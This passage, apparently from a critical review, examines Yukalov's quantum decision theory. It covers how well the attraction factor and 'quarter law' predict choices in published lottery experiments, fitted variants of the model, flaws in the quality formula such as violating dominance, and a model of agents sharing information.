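Feelings about the two lotteries could explain this only if they depended on how people expressed the value. Shubatt and Yang explain both these results and preference reversals by the difficulty of comparing a lottery with the prices on offer. Their model combines ordinary expected utility with noise from this difficulty. It reproduces several patterns that economists had taken as evidence of probability weighting, though some features of the data remain unexplained.

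Their model concerns stated values, and it explains the instability of prices better than it explains why most people, choosing directly, prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. It also doesn't obviously explain the choice between $50 and a film star's kiss. Both lotteries in that choice offered a 1% chance, so neither was harder to multiply out, yet the share of people choosing the kiss rose by 35 percentage points when the prizes became unlikely. Difficulty with arithmetic therefore cannot fully explain the result, although a kiss may be harder to value than $50 for reasons other than the feeling it arouses.

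To separate the effects of feeling and difficulty, an experiment would have to change how strongly people feel about a prize while keeping its value, odds and layout the same. Pachur and colleagues came closest, but they did not use Allais or common-ratio pairs, and their outcomes without numbers were also harder to calculate with. An experiment could instead give everyone an ordinary Allais problem and show half of them photographs or vivid descriptions of what the prize money could buy, which would leave the arithmetic unchanged.

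## How well the attraction factor predicts choices

Yukalov estimates the attraction factor by subtracting the utility factor from the observed share of people who chose an option. He then checks whether the average gap is close to the 0.25 that the quarter law predicts. The experiments on electric shocks, side effects and sweating hands did not measure an attraction factor.

### Eighteen published problems

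Yukalov took 18 choices from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, ten about gains and eight about losses. His method correctly predicted the majority's choice in all 18. On average, 77% of people made the majority choice, compared with a predicted 75%, and the average attraction factor was 0.27. Yukalov and Yukalova call this "perfect agreement" with the quarter law.

Predicting 18 majority choices correctly is a success, and it doesn't depend on the exact base in the quality formula, since any base between about 4.7 and 59 gives the same 18 predictions. But the eight loss problems add little evidence, because their predictions mirror those for gains. One loss problem is also identical to another except that its payoffs are ten times larger, and both have shares of 69% and 31%, so Yukalov may have counted one result twice. He also devised the formula decades after the results became public.

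The average of 0.27 is much weaker evidence than the 18 correct majorities. Yukalov and Sornette say in *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory* (2018) that Kahneman and Tversky selected their problems to show expected utility theory failing, which takes clear majorities. The two options in each problem have equal or nearly equal expected payoffs, so the utility factor is always about one half, and the average attraction factor is the average majority minus one half. Anything that makes about three quarters of people agree, such as probability weighting or a shared habit of avoiding difficult comparisons, will therefore produce an average of about 0.25. So would majorities spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

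A better test is whether the method can tell a large majority from a small one.

| Predicted majority | Number of problems | Observed majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2 | 80% and 92% |
| 75% | 14 | 69% to 92%, average 78% |
| 77% | 2 | 58% and 65% |

The attraction factor does not predict how strongly people agree on each problem. Its predictions barely vary between problems, and where they do, they vary in the wrong direction (their correlation with the observed shares is −0.62). They miss by 8.6 percentage points on average, while guessing 75% every time would miss by 8.2. With about 100 people per problem, chance alone would give the observed shares a standard deviation of about 4 points, but it is about 9, so the problems do differ in how strongly people agree.

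Yukalov and Sornette have tried to refine the 0.25 figure. In *Quantitative Predictions in Quantum Decision Theory*, they make the typical attraction factor depend on how many choices in a set are difficult because the options are almost equally useful. They counted 9 difficult choices among 14 of Kahneman and Tversky's problems and predicted an average of 0.274. An advantage of this method is that researchers can calculate the figure before seeing any choices. But the change from 0.25 to 0.274 is about as large as the chance variation in an average over 14 such problems, so these data cannot show whether it is an improvement.

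### Ninety-one pairs, two sessions

Yukalov's larger test uses data that Murphy and ten Brincke had analysed in 2018. In Berlin, 142 people chose between lotteries in 91 pairs, with payoffs from −100 to 100, and were given the same pairs again about two weeks later. Yukalov reports an average attraction factor of 0.22 for gains, losses and mixtures of the two in both sessions, except for losses in the first session, where it was 0.21.

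His tables contain only 67 of the 91 pairs. He left out the pairs in which the observed share was within 0.1 of the utility factor in both sessions, because he treated such small gaps as noise and the lotteries as emotionally neutral. That removed 8 pairs with gains, 6 with losses and 10 mixed ones. Since the attraction factor in each of these 24 pairs is at most 0.1 in size, the average over all 91 must be between 0.16 and 0.19. The cut-off also makes an average near 0.25 more likely, because it removes only small values. With 142 people, the standard error of a share is at most about 4 percentage points, so some of the discarded gaps were probably real but small.

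The average of 0.16 agrees with 0.25 only within the error of 0.1 that Yukalov allows, and with that much allowance, any average between 0.15 and 0.35 would confirm the law.

In five of the mixed pairs, the utility factor of the option Yukalov lists is exactly 0 because of the wealth he adds when the expected utilities have opposite signs. Between 27% and 45% of people still chose these options, and the method attributes all of those choices to emotion. Without these five pairs, the first-session average for the mixed lotteries falls from 0.22 to 0.19.

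The larger test also does not check whether the quality formula predicts which lottery is more attractive. Yukalov counts a lottery as attractive if more people chose it than its utility factor implies, so he takes the sign of the attraction factor from the choices themselves. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) lists the payoffs for the only four pairs in which the majority changed sides between sessions, so opinion on them must have been fairly evenly divided. For those pairs the formula predicts majorities of 76%, 75%, 77% and 84%. These are the hardest cases and do not show how the formula performs in general. But when two options are about equally useful, the account can predict an even split only if their qualities and their numbers of gains and losses are also tied.

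The same data support the idea that choice is partly random more strongly than they support the quarter law. On average, people changed 29% of their answers between the sessions. If everyone has the same probability p of choosing an option, the share who switch should be 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when opinion is evenly divided and 18% when it is divided 90 to 10. Kovalenko and colleagues, who include Yukalov, found that the observed shares followed this formula but were slightly lower. Most of the gap disappeared when they divided people into two groups, about three quarters who usually side with the majority and one quarter who often do not. Choices therefore fluctuate much as the account assumes, but these data do not show whether feelings are the cause.

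An earlier test, *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices* (2016), gave 27 people 200 choices each between a sure sum and a chance of 50 Swiss francs. It proposed calibrating the attraction factor and characterising individuals as next steps, and later researchers have done both.

### Fitted versions

Kovalenko and colleagues estimated the attraction factor from the Berlin data instead of fixing it at 0.25. Write U for the value of a lottery in prospect theory. Their utility factor is

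f(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ[U(B) − U(A)]))

where φ measures how reliably people choose the option with the higher value. The share choosing A is then

p(A) = f(A) + min[f(A), f(B)] × tanh(a[V(A) − V(B)])

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so p stays between 0 and 1. V is a second expected utility, calculated with an exponential function that flattens quickly as wealth grows. The parameter a measures how strongly people respond to V. Setting a to 0 gives ordinary prospect theory with random error.

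They fitted both models to the first session and predicted the second.

| Prediction of the second session | Prospect theory | With attraction factor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors, all pairs | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Pairs with losses only | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Mixed pairs | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Pairs with gains only | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Individual choices predicted correctly | 73% | 74% |

Adding the attraction factor reduces the typical error in a predicted share from about 9 percentage points to 8. Almost all of the improvement comes from choices involving big losses. People started with 100 units and could lose up to 100. With the fitted parameters, V is about 150 times steeper at zero wealth than at 100, so the extra term hardly matters unless someone could lose nearly everything. Dread of ruin would explain this, but so would a utility function with the right shape for large losses.

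The fitted model does not support the quarter law. Yukalov's calculation starts from expected money and gives an average attraction factor of 0.22 over the pairs he kept. The fitted model starts from prospect theory and gives a small attraction factor for most pairs in the same data. How much of a choice counts as emotional therefore depends on what counts as rational, and the supposedly rational part of the fitted model includes probability weighting, which Kahneman and Tversky proposed as a departure from rational choice. Prospect theory alone also predicted the second-session shares with a correlation of 0.93, which counts against the claim that rival theories have no predictive power.

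The second session is fairly easy to predict, because it used the same people and lotteries as the first. Predicting that each majority would stay the same would have been right for 87 of the 91 pairs. Kovalenko and colleagues argue that predictions of individual choices have little room for improvement. If people choose at random with the fitted probabilities, even predictions based on those exact probabilities would be right for only about 75% of choices. But this limit is calculated from the fitted model, so a model that included factors missing from the fitted one might do better.

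In *Estimation and Comparison Between Rank-Dependent Expected Utility, Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Sornette, Ferro and Kovalenko (2021) also added an attraction factor to a theory that weights probabilities but values total wealth. When they fitted all the choices together, adding the factor always improved the fit, and the version built on prospect theory fitted best. A model with the factor includes the model without it as a special case, so it cannot fit the same data worse. Prediction therefore matters more than fit here.

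Zhang and Kjellström (2021), in *A Subjective Model of Human Decision Making Based on Quantum Decision Theory*, went further by letting the attraction factor depend on the situation. In their data, people had one or three seconds to choose between a sure number of points and a gamble with the same average payoff. The screen described the sure option as either points to keep or points to lose, and in some rounds people had to reach a target score to keep their points. The attraction factor had terms for the wording (stronger under time pressure), the result of the previous gamble, and the distance to the target.

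Zhang and Kjellström fitted the model to each person and tested it on trials they had held back:

| Model | 19 people | 55 people |
|---|---|---|
| No attraction factor | 75.7% | 67.7% |
| Wording and time pressure | 80.2% | 71.7% |
| All terms | 81.2% | 72.4% |

The full model also predicted choices more accurately than prospect theory and three machine-learning methods. The best of these, a random forest (a combination of many decision trees), predicted 80.0% of choices in the first dataset.

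The terms clearly improve prediction, and the effect of wording is hard to explain without some psychological influence. But the model without an attraction factor doesn't use the wording, the time limit or the target. The random forest uses all three and came within about a point of the full model, so most of the improvement seems to come from this information rather than from the formula p = f + q. The target term need not be emotional either, since someone who is far behind with few rounds left has a good reason to gamble. The fitted attraction factors also averaged zero, partly because half the trials used each wording, so this study does not test the quarter law either.

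### Three consequences of the quality formula

The fitted models replace the quality formula, but Yukalov's parameter-free predictions rely on it. Some of its consequences are very hard to believe.

Suppose people choose between a sure 1 and an even chance of 1 or 1.01. The gamble stochastically dominates the sure sum, because it never pays less and may pay more. The sure sum has a quality of 30, while the gamble has (1 + 1.01) × √30 ≈ 11. The utility factors are almost equal, so the account predicts that 75% will take the sure 1. If the better prize is raised to 4.4, the sure 1 still has the higher quality, and the account predicts that a small majority (52%) will take it.

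The formula fails here because it raises 30 to the power of each probability separately. As with Allais's sure million in the ticket table, splitting a certainty into parts lowers its quality even if every part pays the same. Splitting a small probability raises quality instead. A 20% chance of 10 has a quality of 19.7, but two 10% chances of 10 have a combined quality of 28.1. The effect changes direction at a probability of about 41%, and splitting a prize into enough small pieces can make its quality as large as we like. We could merge equal payoffs before applying the formula, but then the quality of a certainty would drop from 30 to 11 as soon as one half of it paid a cent more. Bernheim and Sprenger's participants valued a 60% chance of a prize and two 30% chances of it almost equally, whereas the formula gives the split version 28% less quality.

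The account also goes wrong with very unlikely prizes. A sure 30 has a quality of 30 × 30 = 900. A one-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 has a quality of just over 1,000, because 30 to the power of almost zero is almost 1. The gamble's expected payoff is a millionth of a unit, so its utility factor is almost 0. But it gains 0.25 for being more attractive, so the account predicts that a quarter of people will give up a sure 30 for it. A gamble gains this 0.25 whenever its prize is more than 30 times the sure sum, however unlikely the prize is. Even an impossible prize would add to a lottery's quality if someone listed it with a probability of 0.

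Prospect theory once had a similar defect. If each probability is weighted separately, Tversky and Kahneman's curve gives a 50% chance a weight of about 0.42, so an even gamble between 1 and 1.01 is worth 0.42 × 2.01 ≈ 0.84, less than a sure 1. Ferro's *Horse-race between decision-making models* (2018) explains that the economist John Quiggin found the remedy in 1982. His method ranks the payoffs and makes their weights add up to 1, which prevents violations of dominance. Tversky and Kahneman adopted it in 1992 in cumulative prospect theory. The better prize then gets a weight of 0.42 and the other gets 0.58, so the gamble is worth slightly more than 1.

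The same method would repair the quality formula. Each payoff's weight would be 30 to the power of the chance of winning at least that much, minus 30 to the power of the chance of winning more. Quality would then respect dominance, splitting a prize would not change it, and a one-in-a-billion chance would add almost nothing to it. But the repaired formula would mispredict 7 of Kahneman and Tversky's 18 majority choices. Those seven come from the four gain problems in which most people preferred the less likely prize, and three loss problems that mirror them.

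The top prize's weight becomes 30 to the power of its probability, minus 1, which rises more than in proportion to the probability. Between two single prizes with the same expected payoff, the repaired formula therefore always gives the likelier one a higher value, so it cannot explain why 72% of people preferred a 0.1% chance of 5,000 to a sure 5. The original formula is right about long shots because of the same feature that makes it absurd for remote prizes. Prospect theory avoids this trade-off because its weighting curve starts at 0 but rises steeply for small probabilities.

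Repairing the formula would only partly solve the dominance problem. The gamble between 1 and 1.01 would become the more attractive option, but the utility factors would still be about one half each. The account would therefore predict that 25% of people take the sure 1, even though the gamble never pays less and might pay slightly more.

### What the replies cost

Yukalov anticipates some of these objections. He says that the attraction factor is random for any one person and any one choice, so the quarter law describes only averages over many people and many choices. If so, an observed share of 58% where the law predicts 77% doesn't refute it. But then the law can be tested only on sets of problems, and the result depends on which problems a researcher includes. The average is 0.27 for the problems that Kahneman and Tversky selected and at most 0.19 for all the Berlin pairs. The reply also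 weakens the account's explanation of the Allais problem, which relies on predicted shares for two particular choices.

He also says that attractiveness depends on context, including the person, the moment and the other options available. This is plausible, and Zhang and Kjellström's results support it. But if researchers identify the context only after a prediction has failed, no result can count against the account. To avoid this, they would have to say beforehand which features of a situation matter and in which direction, as Yukalov and Sornette did when they linked the factor to the number of difficult choices.

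The most specific reply is that the quality formula is meant for lotteries whose utilities are close, though Yukalov does not say how close they have to be. This restriction excludes the one-in-a-billion prize but not the violation of dominance, where the expected payoffs are 1 and 1.005, closer than in several of the 18 problems. Yukalov and Yukalova also use the formula, without comment, for the second Allais choice, where the expected payoffs are 0.5 and 0.11 million. If that pair counts as close, the restriction excludes very little, and if it does not, the account has no rule for the sign of the attraction factor in half of the Allais problem.

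### Agents who compare choices

In Yukalov and Yukalova's 2026 network, feelings fade as agents learn about one another's choices. Yukalov (2015), in *Role of information in decision making of social agents*, had already argued that consultation reduces deviations from expected utility theory. The new model makes this a calculation. If an agent starts with an attraction factor q and has accumulated information M, the factor becomes

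q × exp(−M)

The more the agents' choice probabilities differ, the larger M is. A second parameter, between 0 and 1, controls how much agents copy one another.

In the Allais simulation, when the long-memory group starts with an attraction factor of 0.25 towards the sure million and the short-memory group with −0.30, the first group's factor falls to 0 and the second group's shrinks only to −0.26. The drift towards the utility factor is not always complete. If the second group starts at 0.10, the first group's factor falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and stays there, because the two groups now choose alike and have nothing more to learn from each other. If both groups start at 0.25, nothing changes, and 67% keep choosing the sure million indefinitely. When the tendency to copy is very strong, some groups never settle.

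Yukalov and Yukalova have not tested the model on data. They simulate one choice and leave applications to future research. They cite earlier experiments in which people who exchanged information moved closer to expected utility theory. Those experiments support the general direction of the model's prediction, but they do not test the exponential formula, the two kinds of memory or the predicted end point.

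The model's most distinctive prediction is that people who already choose in the same proportions will not influence one another. An experimenter could test this by measuring how often each person takes the sure million, grouping people with similar rates, and having each group discuss the choice. The model can explain the effect of discussion in Moskowitz's 1974 experiment only if his subjects differed in how often they would have taken the sure sum.
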